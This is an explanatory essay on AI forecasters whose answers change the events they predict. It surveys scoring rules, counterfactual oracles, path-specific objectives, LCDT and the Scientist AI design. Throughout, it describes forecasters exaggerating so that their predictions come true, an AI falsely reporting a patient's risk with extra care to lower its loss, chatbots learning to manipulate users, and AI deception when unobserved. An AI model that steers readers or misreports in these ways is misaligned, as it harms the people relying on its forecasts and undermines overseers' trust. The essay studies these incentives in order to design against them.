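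The strength of the reaction was only weakly correlated with these errors (0.31), and the position of the self-consistent forecast mattered more. But real readers' reactions may not resemble the randomly generated formulas used in the simulations. The simulations also computed the best-scoring forecasts directly, without training an AI, so they measure how large the incentive is, not how often an AI would act on it.

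### Retraining toward 0.6 or searching for 1.0

Whether an AI finds the best-scoring forecast depends on how its developers train it. Repeated retraining on fresh records moves the bank's forecast toward 0.6, as in the first section.

That forecast is performatively stable. Researchers call 1.0 *performatively optimal*, because it has the lowest loss once we count its effect on the outcomes. The matcher in the last section looked for a stable forecast, and the exaggerator looked for an optimal one.

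Suppose an AI announces a forecast of 0.9, so that 75% of banks have runs. Some training methods take each outcome as given and calculate how a slightly different forecast would have scored against it. Since 0.9 is higher than 0.75, a slightly lower forecast would have scored better on average, so training lowers the forecast until it reaches 0.6.

Other methods try different announcements and let depositors react to each. Announcing 0.85 gives an expected loss of 0.215, and announcing 0.95 gives 0.205. Training therefore raises the forecast until it reaches 1.0.

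Oesterheld and colleagues divided common training methods into those that behave like repeated retraining and those that can lead to the optimal forecast. Ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts a model to reduce its error on each observed outcome, is in the first group. The second group includes policy-gradient methods, a kind of reinforcement learning that makes rewarded outputs more common; Q-learning, which estimates a score for every possible forecast and picks the forecast with the highest score; and a search for training settings that give the best total score.

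Hudson adds that a model might learn to compare possible forecasts by their expected scores, or might learn from historical data to pursue accuracy and keep pursuing it once it can influence events. Competition between companies could have a similar effect even if none of them trained its AI to influence events. Suppose two AI services each publish forecasts for their own hundred banks, one always announcing 0.6 and the other 1.0. A newspaper that compared their records would probably find that the service that exaggerated had the lower loss, and might cancel its contract with the honest one.

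### Learners that found hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether learning algorithms find ways to make their own task easier. They called an incentive hidden if it exists but the algorithm doesn't act on it.

In one test, a model repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so zero is the best prediction for each. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first becomes perfectly predictable in the next round. The model can therefore improve its later score by making a worse prediction now.

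Models trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never did this. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains several models in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, many models gave up accuracy on the second number to make the first easier to predict. The measure of accuracy hadn't changed, so the new behavior came from how the researchers selected models.

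They also tested Q-learning in a game where one action brings a higher reward now and the other improves the next round. They set the algorithm to maximize only the immediate reward, but in three of five runs it chose the action with the later benefit 80% to 90% of the time. Because it usually repeated its last action, it often took that action when an earlier choice had improved conditions, and it attributed the good result to the current action.

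A simulated news recommender gave similar results to the test with two numbers. Population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests more and shifted the audience sooner toward a single type of user. The extra change appeared only in models that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weaker models couldn't exploit the incentive.

Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again by moving models between copies of the environment, so that a model wouldn't benefit from changes it had made earlier. This largely worked in the two simple tests but not in the recommender. All these models were small, and the researchers had built the incentive into each environment. The experiments show that some methods can find such an incentive, but not how strong it would be for a deployed forecaster.

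### Language models trained on real events

Language models now make forecasts too, and developers often train them with the kind of method that can lead a forecaster to announce 1.0. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), a model with 14 billion parameters writes a probability and receives the negative Brier score as its reward. But it trained on more than 110,000 events from the prediction market Polymarket that had already been decided. Its forecasts couldn't change those outcomes, so f was fixed and the Brier score rewarded honesty. *AlphaBet* (2026), which rewards an agent for forecasts on a series of dates, also uses questions with known answers.

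*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained three small open models to forecast events that hadn't happened yet. Each evening, the models received 500 questions, searched the web and gave probabilities. A day later, the system collected the outcomes and used them to train the models. After eight days, accuracy, Brier scores and calibration had generally improved. However, the system stored the forecasts for scoring and didn't send them to people who might act on them. Some questions also concerned outcomes that a forecast could hardly influence, such as whether the high temperature in Dallas would be 84 or 85°F.

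Publishing the forecasts might not be enough to teach these models to steer events. The training method, GRPO, samples four forecasts for each question and rewards each by how its score compares with the others. All four are scored against the same outcome. Suppose the four forecasts of a bank run are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 1.0, and the system publishes 1.0, which raises the chance of a run to 0.8. The run becomes easier to predict for all four, so the published forecast gains no advantage from having changed the outcome. On average, 0.8 scores best because it matches the new chance. Over many rounds, this should move the forecasts toward 0.6, as repeated retraining does.

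The result could change if the system sent each of the four forecasts to a different bank's depositors. A forecast that made its own bank more predictable would then score better than the others, and training would favor it. This is an inference from how GRPO works, and Han and colleagues didn't test it.

The closest experimental evidence comes from chatbots that developers rewarded for pleasing users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) found that reinforcement learning on simulated feedback can produce manipulation even if only a very small fraction of users reward it, and that the models learned to target those users. The models were rewarded for approval rather than accuracy, but rewards for accuracy would also depend on readers' reactions if those reactions decided whether a forecast came true.

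*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that models trained on outcomes can drift toward forecasts of 0% or 100% if training goes on too long. This can happen even with questions that are already settled, where a model can't steer the outcome, so extreme forecasts alone wouldn't prove that a model had learned to steer.

Other changes to the reward could strengthen the incentive. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), models did best on open-ended questions when the reward combined the Brier score with a bonus for naming the correct answer. The bonus makes sense when the answer is already fixed. If the forecast could influence the event, the bonus would directly reward the model for an answer that came true because the model gave it.

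Some proposals would reward forecasts that people use while the outcome is still open. In *Recursive forecasting*, a post for the AI safety organization Redwood Research, Arun suggests breaking a long-range forecast into monthly steps. Each month, the AI would earn a reward for predicting its own next forecast, and the last forecast would be scored against the event. Arun warns of a case in which AI companies ask whether their rivals will keep to cautious release schedules. The AI forecasts that most will speed up, and each company then speeds up to avoid falling behind, which makes the forecast correct. Arun therefore recommends the method for forecasts that don't substantially affect the outcome.

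### Changing how the score works

Developers could ask the AI about a world in which nobody receives its answer, or train it without any signal from outcomes. The next two sections examine these approaches. Other researchers keep the reward for accuracy but calculate it differently.

For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues found proper scoring rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to self-consistent as a developer likes, provided the developer knows a limit on how strongly readers react. These rules make the penalty for misreporting grow exponentially along the probability scale, so it outweighs the gain from influence. The same small error can then draw a vastly larger penalty near two-thirds than near one-half, and an AI trained this way might forecast badly where the penalties are small. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that any rule with this guarantee has the same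 defect. For three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can give the guarantee.

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, added audits. These impose an expected penalty that grows with the distance between the forecaster's announcement and the correct forecast, which for the bank is 0.6. If the penalty is k/2 times the squared distance, the best-scoring announcement is 0.6 + 0.1/k, as long as this is no more than 1. Setting k = 1 lowers the announcement to 0.7, and k = 10 lowers it to 0.61, but no value of k lowers it to exactly 0.6.

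Chan's solution is to give the forecaster a fixed reward, whatever the outcome, instead of rewarding accuracy. Only the audit penalty then depends on its report, so the forecaster does best by reporting honestly. This is like paying a human expert a salary and investigating suspected fraud.

As Chan acknowledges, it isn't clear how to audit an algorithm, and the penalty assumes that the auditor can tell how far a report is from the truth. A developer can easily subtract a penalty during training, but to calculate it for the bank they would need the number 0.6, and if they had that number they wouldn't need the forecast. Audits are more useful when a developer can investigate a few forecasts thoroughly but not all of them.

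Readers can't simply correct for the exaggeration, because its direction depends on how people react. Chan also modeled elections in which a forecast of near-certain victory keeps the favorite's supporters at home. In those elections, the best-scoring forecast understates the favorite's chances.

Boeken and colleagues instead remove uncertainty from the score. In the bank table, the error column alone gives 0 for the honest announcement of 0.6 and 0.04 for 1.0, so exaggeration no longer pays. A single outcome can't separate error from uncertainty, but two or more outcomes under the same forecast can. If n similar banks receive the forecast p and a share x of them have runs, the estimated error is

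(x − p)² − x(1 − x)/(n − 1).

The subtraction corrects for chance variation in the number of runs. Suppose the AI announces a 1.0 probability of a run for each of ten banks, and eight have runs. The estimate is 0.04 − 0.16/9, or about 0.02. If the true chance of a run is 0.8, the estimate averages out to the true error of 0.04 over many such groups.

In Perdomo's example, any announcement makes itself correct, so every announcement has zero error under this score. That also removes the AI's reason to prefer a run that is certain to happen, but it doesn't give the AI a reason to choose the announcement that is best for depositors. The score also requires several independent outcomes with the same underlying chance. A chatbot that gives similar forecasts to thousands of separate users might have them, but a forecaster of one famous bank wouldn't. Outcomes at several banks aren't independent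 either if a run on one spreads to the others.

### Making forecasters compete

Hudson's repair is for forecasts people use to choose between options. Hudson's 2025 version of *Joint Scoring Rules* gives the example of an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is over 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. An AI that minimizes its expected Brier loss will announce exactly 70%. The patient then gets no extra care and has a 90% risk of death, and the AI's expected loss is 0.13. If the AI announced 71%, the patient would get extra care, but the AI's expected loss would rise to 0.42.

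The hospital could ask for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without. If the AI honestly answered 20% and 90%, the hospital would provide the care, and the AI's expected loss would be 0.16. But the AI could falsely claim that the risk with care is 95%. The hospital would then withhold the care, nobody would find out that the claim was false, and the AI's expected loss would be only 0.09 for its correct forecast of 90%. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that with one forecaster, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that the decision-maker gets the best option.

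Hudson uses two or more forecasters and scores each one on how much better it does than the others, with the scores adding up to zero. Because the forecasters are predicting the same event, its uncertainty affects their losses equally and cancels out, leaving only the difference between their errors. A forecaster therefore gains nothing by making the event more predictable.

The hospital also needs a suitable decision rule, such as acting on the most favorable forecast for each option. If one AI forecasts a 95% risk with extra care and the other honestly forecasts 20%, the hospital provides the care. The false forecast has an error of 0.56, so the dishonest AI loses 0.56 points and the honest one gains them. If both forecasts are dishonest, either AI can raise its score by forecasting honestly. An AI that makes a bad option look good also loses points, because the hospital chooses that option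 and discovers the error. Hudson proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules can provide this guarantee.

The same cancellation occurs in the bank example if depositors respond to the average of two announcements. When one AI announces 1.0 and the other 0.6, the chance of a run is 0.7. The exaggerating AI has a squared error of 0.09 and its rival 0.01, so it loses by 0.08. In this example, 0.6 is each AI's best announcement whatever the other announces.

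Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight possible actions and eight outcomes, deliberately training models on the effect their forecasts had on the decision-maker. Without competition, the models became very accurate about the actions the decision-maker chose. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. When the models competed under zero-sum scoring, both their accuracy across all actions and the decision-maker's results kept improving.

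In another experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate the choice. Zero-sum training between two differing forecasts from the same model reduced the manipulation faster and further than merely removing the incentive for it. Hudson suspects this is because the decision-maker tried a wider range of actions during training.

The proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, so they don't guarantee honesty when one AI has better information about a patient than its rival. In simulations, though, models with differing forecasts remained honest. Forecasts for options that nobody chooses can also stay somewhat inaccurate, because the rule doesn't score them.

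The options must also be detailed enough. Hudson imagines a professor who asks for forecasts about nearby restaurants but not about the dishes. By predicting that the professor won't enjoy a restaurant, an AI could influence the professor to order something cheap there. Asking about dishes as well prevents this. Hudson shows that an efficient search can handle very long lists of options, but someone still has to think of what to include.

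Boeken and colleagues discuss the simpler approach of rewarding a single forecaster according to how well the decision turns out for the user. They add a bonus for accuracy, small enough that the AI never gains by steering the user to a worse option. In the intensive care unit, the AI would earn most of its reward when patients survived, so it would have an incentive to get the hospital to provide the extra care. But the developer has to put a value on every outcome, including pain, disability and cost. Zero-sum scoring avoids this by leaving those judgments to the hospital.

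## Can an objective leave out the effects that pass through readers?

The scoring rules in the last section include a forecast's effect on depositors in the score but are designed to cancel the reward for it. Developers could instead keep the effect out of the score, either by scoring the AI on a world in which nobody reads its answer or by calculating its reward as if readers hadn't reacted.

For the bank, both methods can produce the no-answer forecast of 0.3. Both disregard what readers do with an answer, so they resemble the legal rule that a person's free choice breaks the causal link between advice and harm.

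### A score for answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke designed the *counterfactual oracle* for an AI so capable that it might talk its users into giving it more control. It earns rewards only for answers that nobody reads, so persuading people never pays. Each question goes through these steps:

1. Somebody asks about something a machine can check later, such as whether the bank has a run this month.
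2. The AI answers.
3. A random draw decides whether to erase the answer. Suppose this happens 5% of the time.
4. If the answer survives, the system shuts the AI down with a reward of zero and only then shows people the answer.
5. If the draw erases the answer, nobody ever sees it. An automated system waits for the outcome and rewards the AI according to a proper scoring rule.

An erased answer can't frighten depositors, so the chance of a run is then 0.3 whatever the AI said. The expected loss for an answer of p is (p − 0.3)² + 0.21.

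| The AI answers | Expected loss if depositors read it | Expected loss if nobody reads it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

Only the last column affects the reward, so the AI does best by answering 0.3. It answers before the draw, so people read 0.3 in the other 95% of cases.

The quality of the answers people read depends on how well the unread answers are scored. If a doctor asks whether a treatment will work, someone has to give the treatment and measure the result even if the answer is erased. Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against responding to an erasure by asking a second AI the same question. If staff published a second AI's answer of 0.3, the chance of a run would rise to 0.45, and the first AI, anticipating this, would answer 0.45. If they kept asking identical AIs until an answer wasn't erased, each AI's best answer would be the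 self-consistent 0.6.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, asked whether the design needed a reward function. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, replied that a system that predicts the next item in a sequence would also work. Its record of past forecasts and outcomes would include a marker wherever the system had erased a forecast. The system would then make every new forecast as if that marker had just appeared, which gives 0.3 for the bank.

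Without the marker, the predictor has to account for its readers' reactions and look for a self-consistent forecast, here 0.6. Armstrong suggests using the gap between the two predictions to estimate how manipulative a forecast might be. But a warning that saves lives could also produce a large gap, so the gap measures influence, whether or not it is manipulative.

### Holding the depositors' route fixed

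A causal graph of the bank helps show what each design changes. An arrow means that one thing directly affects another. One chain of arrows leads from the answer to the depositors' decisions, then to the run, then to the score. Another arrow goes straight from the answer to the score, because the score compares the answer with what happened.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the counterfactual oracle with two copies of such a graph. People read the AI's answer in one copy, but its score comes from the other, where nobody reads the answer. The AI therefore can't improve its score by influencing the depositors who read the answer.

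Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, remove this incentive without erasing any answers. They calculate the reward as if the answer had no effect on the depositors' decisions, even though real depositors still read it and react to it.

This *path-specific objective* requires a default action, which for the bank can be giving no answer. The developer estimates what depositors would do by default, holds their decisions there and scores each possible answer. Suppose a run happens exactly when depositors panic, and without an answer they panic 30% of the time. The expected loss is then

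0.3(1 − p)² + 0.7p² = (p − 0.3)² + 0.21,

so the best answer is again 0.3.

This result depends on the default. If the default announcement were 0.3, the developer would hold the chance of a run at 0.45, which would become the best answer. If a company used each month's announcement as the next month's default, its announcements would drift toward 0.6, as they would if it repeatedly retrained its model.

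Farquhar and colleagues intend the method for what they call *delicate* parts of the world, which are easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for. People's political beliefs are one example, because it might be unethical for a developer to rank them. The price of an asset is another, because deliberately influencing it may be illegal.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short path. Pushing the person into the river opens that path and earns 10 points, while the long path earns 1. An ordinary agent pushes the person. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person stayed in place, so it takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short one. They say that such an agent doesn't intend to use the person's position, in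 roughly the sense that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner defined.

They also repeated the simulation of a news recommender from the last section, this time calculating scores as if users' interests had developed without the recommender's influence. Interests still drifted, but more slowly than under ordinary training, and there was no meaningful loss of accuracy. The simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their interests somewhat.

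Removing the reward for an effect therefore doesn't remove the effect. Farquhar and colleagues say their method makes a system safe only if the delicate part of the world is also *stable*, meaning unintended side effects are unlikely to be bad. They regard proving stability as an open problem. The bank's depositors don't seem stable in this sense, because an honest announcement of 0.3 still raises the chance of a run to 0.45.

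The calculation can also be difficult. Experiments can in principle measure the effects of a single forecast, but in a long conversation each answer changes what the user asks next, and experiments generally can't separate the effects that pass through the user from the others without further assumptions. A developer can separate them in a simulation, but the result depends on how realistic the simulated users are.

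### Reasoning as if nobody will react

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* proposes "lonely causal decision theory" (LCDT), in which an AI chooses as if nothing it does could change what other agents decide. Before comparing its options, the AI takes its causal graph and cuts the last arrow on every path from its own decision to another agent's decision. It does the same for paths to its own future decisions.

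The AI still needs an estimate of what depositors will do. LCDT bases this estimate on what the AI expected to announce before making its choice. If the AI expected to announce m on average, it puts the chance of a run at 0.3 + 0.5m and announces that number. An AI that expected to stay silent would therefore announce 0.3. One that expected to announce 0.3 would announce 0.45, and one whose expectation matched its final answer would announce 0.6. The proposal doesn't specify how to calculate the expectation. The method makes little difference in most of the proposal's own examples, but it determines the forecast here.

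LCDT is meant to prevent deception. Suppose an AI can't tell whether a supervisor is checking its work, and it would score higher by misbehaving when nobody is checking. An ordinary planner may gain by behaving well in case the supervisor is watching. Under LCDT, the AI assumes it can't influence the supervisor, so it has no reason to hide its misbehavior, and the supervisor can catch it during training.

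The same assumption makes the AI useless for many jobs. It couldn't ask someone to open a door, because it would assume that asking makes no difference. If its goal were to win a person's approval, every answer would seem equally good.

A commenter on the proposal notes that the counterfactual oracle breaks the first link in the chain from answer to human decision, while LCDT breaks the last. The difference matters if trading programs, rather than depositors, react to the forecast. The counterfactual oracle still reports 0.3, because an erased answer never reaches the programs. LCDT cuts only the arrows that lead to agents. If the AI's model treats the programs as machinery rather than agents, their reactions stay in the calculation, and an AI that minimizes squared error will again announce 1.0.

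LCDT therefore works only if the AI's model identifies agents correctly. If the model represented a depositor as a collection of brain processes, none of which counted as an agent, there would be no arrow to cut. Another commenter describes a way around the rule that works even when the model identifies agents correctly. The AI could predict which of two buttons a person will press and swap what the buttons do, which would change the result of the person's decision without changing the decision. An adviser that can only answer questions has fewer opportunities to do this sort of thing.

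### The legal rule without its exceptions

Of these designs, LCDT comes closest to Hart and Honoré's rule because it treats human decisions, but not machine reactions, as breaks in the causal chain. However, the legal rule treats only some human decisions this way.

| What reacts to the answer | Hart and Honoré's rule | Counterfactual oracle | LCDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| An informed adult who chooses freely and means to exploit the situation | Breaks the link | Ignores the reaction | Ignores the reaction |
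| An adult whom the answer deceived | Keeps the link | Ignores the reaction | Ignores the reaction |
| A young child, or an adult under pressure | Keeps the link | Ignores the reaction | Ignores the reaction |
| A trading program | Keeps the link | Ignores the reaction | Counts the reaction, unless the AI's model treats the program as an agent |

With a path-specific objective, the developer decides which reactions to ignore. If the objective holds every reader's reaction at what it would have been had the AI given no answer, it gives the same results as the counterfactual oracle.

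Courts have to decide where the exceptions begin. According to the Court of Appeal's *Field 2026 EWCA Crim 413* (2026), Benjamin Field's lawyer drew on sexual offense cases about consent obtained by deception to argue that the trial judge had misdirected the jury on causation. If an objective leaves out every reader's reaction, there is no need to distinguish between kinds of deception.

This helps prevent manipulation. An AI that can't gain from depositors' reactions has no incentive to deceive or pressure them, so fewer depositors should need the law's exceptions. The legal rule doesn't remove a person's motive, because an operator who has bet against the bank still profits from a run even if the law holds only the depositors responsible for it.

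Copying the law's exceptions into an accuracy score could make things worse. Keeping the causal link exposes an adviser to liability in law, but in an accuracy score it lets the AI improve its score by influencing people. Suppose the score ignored the reactions of informed depositors but counted those of deceived ones. If the AI deceived nobody, its best forecast would be 0.3, with an expected loss of 0.21. If it deceived everybody and announced 1.0, its expected loss would fall to 0.20. To discourage deception, a developer would need a separate penalty for it and a reliable way to detect it.

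### No reward for avoiding harm

An AI adviser acts only through its readers, so an objective that leaves out their reactions also leaves out all the harm and good the adviser can do.

Suppose the AI could give either of two answers, both forecasting a 0.3 chance of a bank run. The first gives only the number, and the chance of a run rises to 0.45. The second adds, truthfully, that insurance covers most deposits, which reassures enough people to keep the chance at 0.3. Both answers get the same accuracy score, so training gives the AI no reason to choose the safer one.

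The better adviser in the earlier fasting example would likewise gain nothing by giving the vulnerable user a safer answer. An objective based only on accuracy does not include reasonable care toward that user, which negligence law would require. It also does not include responsibility for giving somebody a reason to act, which can create liability even under Hart and Honoré's rule.

Developers could add other protections, such as having a person or a second system review answers before readers see them. They could also keep some outcomes in the reward. In the news experiment, Farquhar and colleagues left changes in users' interests out of the reward but still rewarded the recommender when good service made users more loyal. A developer could likewise reward an adviser for preventing harm, but that would restore its incentive to influence readers.

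These designs suit forecasters better than advisers on health or relationships, because someone who asks for personal advice usually wants the adviser to consider what will happen if they follow the advice.

### Who needs the no-answer forecast?

Heitzig's objection that a no-answer forecast describes the wrong world applies to all these designs whenever they answer 0.3. A depositor could correct the number if she knew how strongly people react to it, but few depositors would know. If all depositors corrected it, their reactions would change too.

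For doctors, the no-answer forecast is often more useful. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a patient with a 50% risk without treatment and a 10% risk with it. Doctors treat a patient more intensively when the computer's risk score is higher. A self-consistent score might be 30%, which would lead to milder treatment than a score of 50% and leave the patient with a 30% risk. The 30% score would be accurate, but a score of 50% would lead to better care.

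A doctor needs to know the risk that treatment could reduce, while a depositor needs to know what other depositors will do after reading the same forecast. Labeling the number a no-answer forecast would be honest but wouldn't give depositors that information. Heitzig would instead give them a range of probabilities, an approach the next section examines.

### Other AIs can bring the influence back

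The counterfactual oracle also has a problem when people consult more than one AI. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes imagine two companies whose AIs both forecast semiconductor prices. Each AI assumes that nobody will read its own forecast but expects people to read the other's.

Suppose two such AIs forecast the bank run, and depositors react to whichever forecast they see. If the second AI announces q, the first AI's best forecast is 0.3 + 0.5q, and vice versa. Both conditions hold only when each AI announces 0.6. A company that runs several AIs could avoid this by using one random draw to erase all their forecasts together, but competing companies would have to agree to share a draw.

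An answer of 0.6 is at least self-consistent, and neither AI gains by exaggerating as long as it treats the other's answer as fixed. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues warn in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) that an AI might instead expect a similar AI to make the same choice it does. It would then choose as if it were setting both forecasts. Even if nobody read its own answer, its expected loss would be 0.3 − 0.1p, so its best answer would again be 1.0.

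Hubinger and colleagues also consider telling a language model directly that its answer goes unread. This uses *conditioning*, which means giving a model observations and asking what else would be true if they were real. For example, a user might supply a report that everyone ignored the AI's forecast. But people are unlikely to build a powerful forecaster and then ignore it, so the model may infer that something strange has happened. Hubinger and colleagues worry that it could conclude that a deceptive AI has already taken over, and that the model's output would then be dangerous to read.

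They prefer a method similar to the counterfactual oracle. People would commit in advance to ignoring the forecast if a random number generator produced a particular number, then ask the model to assume that this number had come up. The model might still suspect that somebody had tampered with the generator, and other AIs could still respond to what they expected the model to say.

Hubinger and colleagues conclude that users probably need to ask about a world with no powerful AIs. This could work for some scientific questions. But if many of a bank's depositors already ask AI systems about their savings, a forecast for a world without those systems may be a poor guide to the bank's real risk. Asking only about the past avoids some of these problems, because today's answer can't cause last year's bank run, but depositors need warnings about the future.

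### Which predictor does training produce?

Even a well-chosen reward doesn't determine how a trained AI will behave in new situations. Rubi and Johannes point out that if an AI learns only from historical records, its forecasts never affect the outcomes it trains on. A predictor that ignores its own influence and one that exploits it can therefore get identical scores. Their forecasts might differ only once people start reading them, with one predictor giving 0.3 and the other 1.0. The model in the last section, which was trained on decided Polymarket questions, could be either kind.

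Erasing answers to live questions provides better evidence, because the AI then has to forecast events that its answer would have influenced if anyone had read it. A predictor that answers 0.6 for the bank has an expected loss of 0.30, compared with 0.21 for one that answers 0.3, so training favors the second. But this works only if the AI can't tell which answers the system will erase. Otherwise, it could answer 0.3 in those cases and anything in the others without lowering its reward.

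Erasures may still leave some differences between predictors undetected. A predictor that tries to be accurate across all the questions it will ever receive, not just the current one, could distort a published answer so that people ask easier questions later. If the developers choose the training questions in advance, this predictor can't influence them and may look the same as one that treats each question separately. Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle gets no reward for influencing later questions, but training could still produce a predictor that tries to influence them.

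Rubi and Johannes see some reason to hope that training will favor honest reporting. Any good predictor has to estimate the chance of a run. Reporting that estimate is simpler than also working out which false report would score better, and the extra calculation doesn't improve the score when forecasts can't affect outcomes. This is their conjecture, not an experimental result, and they don't know how to make training reliably produce a predictor that ignores all its effects.

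### What unread answers cost

If the system erases one answer in 20, the AI learns only from the outcomes of those erased cases, and in those cases people go without a forecast that might have helped them.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues estimated the size of this drawback for a medical risk score. Doctors use the ASPRE score to decide which pregnant patients should take aspirin to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. If the aspirin works, a new score based on these patients' records would underestimate the risk for similar patients.

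To avoid this, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose withholding the score for a randomly chosen *holdout set* of patients. Doctors treat these patients according to the best practice without the score, and developers use these patients' records for the next version. Using published results and synthetic patient data, the researchers estimated the best size for the holdout set if developers updated the score every five years, a period covering 400,000 pregnancies. One method gave 10,271 patients, or about 2.6%, and another gave 13,313, or about 3.3%. The expected number of pre-eclampsia cases was almost the same with both.

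The share of patients needed in the holdout set also falls as the population grows. If prediction errors shrink in the usual way as data accumulate, a population four times as large needs a holdout set only twice as big. Patients in that set may miss treatment that would have helped them. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that having no holdout set can be worse, because an inaccurate score then affects everyone.

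A holdout set is practical for an adviser with thousands of similar users, but a single famous bank has no comparable group. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes an oracle whose erasures happen only in its planning model, so it never has to withhold a real answer. Its forecast then depends on how well the model represents depositors who haven't read a forecast. A developer could test the model by withholding forecasts from some smaller banks, although their depositors might behave differently from those of the famous bank.

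Another option is to keep every forecast private during training, as in FutureWorld, and stop training the AI before publishing its answers. Nobody then loses a forecast they would otherwise have received, but the AI can't learn from later changes in depositors' behavior. It might also behave differently once it can tell that people are reading its answers.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, avoids erasures by restricting the AI to a short list of answers that people consider safe, such as "yes" and "no". But the AI still earns rewards for answers people read, and a "yes" could start a bank run. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore advise against this design for questions where naming an outcome can make it much more likely.

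## Can an AI forecast the effects of its own answers without aiming at them?

An AI has to model how readers will react to its forecast to tell a depositor what other depositors will do after reading it, but it could also use that model to exploit their reactions. The Scientist AI is a design meant to predict such reactions without exploiting them. It comes from LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025.

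*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and gives a mathematical argument for its safety. The core of the design is a *predictor*, a neural network that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. The predictor keeps no memory of earlier questions. It estimates what each possible answer would lead to, and ordinary code around it chooses which answer people see.

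### Facts and claims

Language models first learn by imitating text, which people write for purposes such as persuading or reassuring someone. Bengio and colleagues worry that a model trained this way also learns to imitate those purposes. They propose labeling every record in the training data as either a fact or a statement. Facts are direct measurements, the results of computations, and proven theorems. Almost everything else is labeled as a statement by a particular source at a particular time.

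The rumor in Merton's story would enter the data as "a customer said on Wednesday that the bank was insolvent". That record is true even though the bank was sound. The predictor estimates separately whether the bank is insolvent, using all the evidence, including the accounts. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an internet flooded with text saying that the Earth is flat. With labeled data, the AI would learn from that text about the people who wrote it and needn't change its estimate of the Earth's shape.

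During training, a second component proposes hypotheses that might explain each record. If the record is a claim, one hypothesis must be that the claim is true. The predictor is therefore trained to estimate whether claims are true, even on subjects where the data contain only claims. Bengio and colleagues assume that this training carries over to new subjects, but they haven't tested that. They also specify what the labeling has to achieve but don't provide an algorithm for it.

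### One target and many possible answers

The predictor's training target is a Bayesian posterior, which is what we get by starting with a probability for every hypothesis and updating on the data. If P₀ stands for the starting probabilities (the prior) and D for the dataset, the target is

P(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D),

the probability of y given x and the data. The training loss is zero only if every answer equals this probability. No computer could calculate the target exactly, so the network approximates it. The target can also be mistaken if the data are poor. But once developers have chosen the prior and the data, nothing that readers later do with an answer can change the target.

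The predictor treats published answers as interventions, in the sense of the do(·) notation from the first section. It learns to answer questions such as "What is the chance of a run if the published forecast is set to 0.6?" Setting an answer may change its estimates of later events but not of earlier ones. So for the mix of sound and weak banks, it has to report 0.7, the chance of a run when someone sets the announcement to 0.8, rather than the 0.8 in the records.

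For the original bank, an accurate predictor gives r(q) = 0.3 + 0.5q for each forecast q that the system might publish. Answering such questions separately removes the incentive to exaggerate. Suppose the published forecast is q, and the predictor estimates that the chance of a run will then be s. Its expected squared error is

(s − r(q))² + r(q)(1 − r(q)).

The second term depends only on q, which the predictor doesn't choose, so the predictor can reduce only the first term. It does that by reporting the true chance, s = r(q). The exaggerator in the earlier sections could gain by announcing 1.0 because the same number was its estimate and also influenced depositors.

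Accurate estimates are harder to get for forecasts that nobody has published. Fornasiere and colleagues call this an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest deliberately creating small situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the data. But results from small situations may not show how the depositors of a famous bank would react. If the predictor estimates the strength of their reaction at 0.6 when it is actually 0.5, a forecast of 0.75 will look self-consistent, but publishing it will produce a chance of 0.675.

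Finally, the design requires *consequence-invariant training*, which never rewards or selects a predictor for what its answers lead to. Developers therefore can't use reinforcement learning on published forecasts, or choose between saved versions of a network by how well their published forecasts turned out. They may still add later outcomes to a new dataset as ordinary records and train on it. Customers could undermine the rule by keeping only the forecasting service with the best record, as the newspaper in an earlier example might.

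### Swapping equally likely futures

Bengio and colleagues also wanted a precise property that an honest predictor would have. Fornasiere and colleagues describe a goal-directed system as one that prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. We can test for such a preference by swapping futures that the evidence doesn't distinguish and checking whether the predictions swap too.

Let σ be a one-to-one rearrangement of possible worlds that leaves the past alone and preserves every prior probability. Write σx for the statement that is true in exactly the rearranged versions of the worlds where x is true. A predictor Q is *consequence-invariant* if

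Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

for every such σ and every pair of questions it can answer. Training is consequence-invariant if each step treats a predictor and its rearranged version alike, so that swapping the futures would simply swap the results of training.

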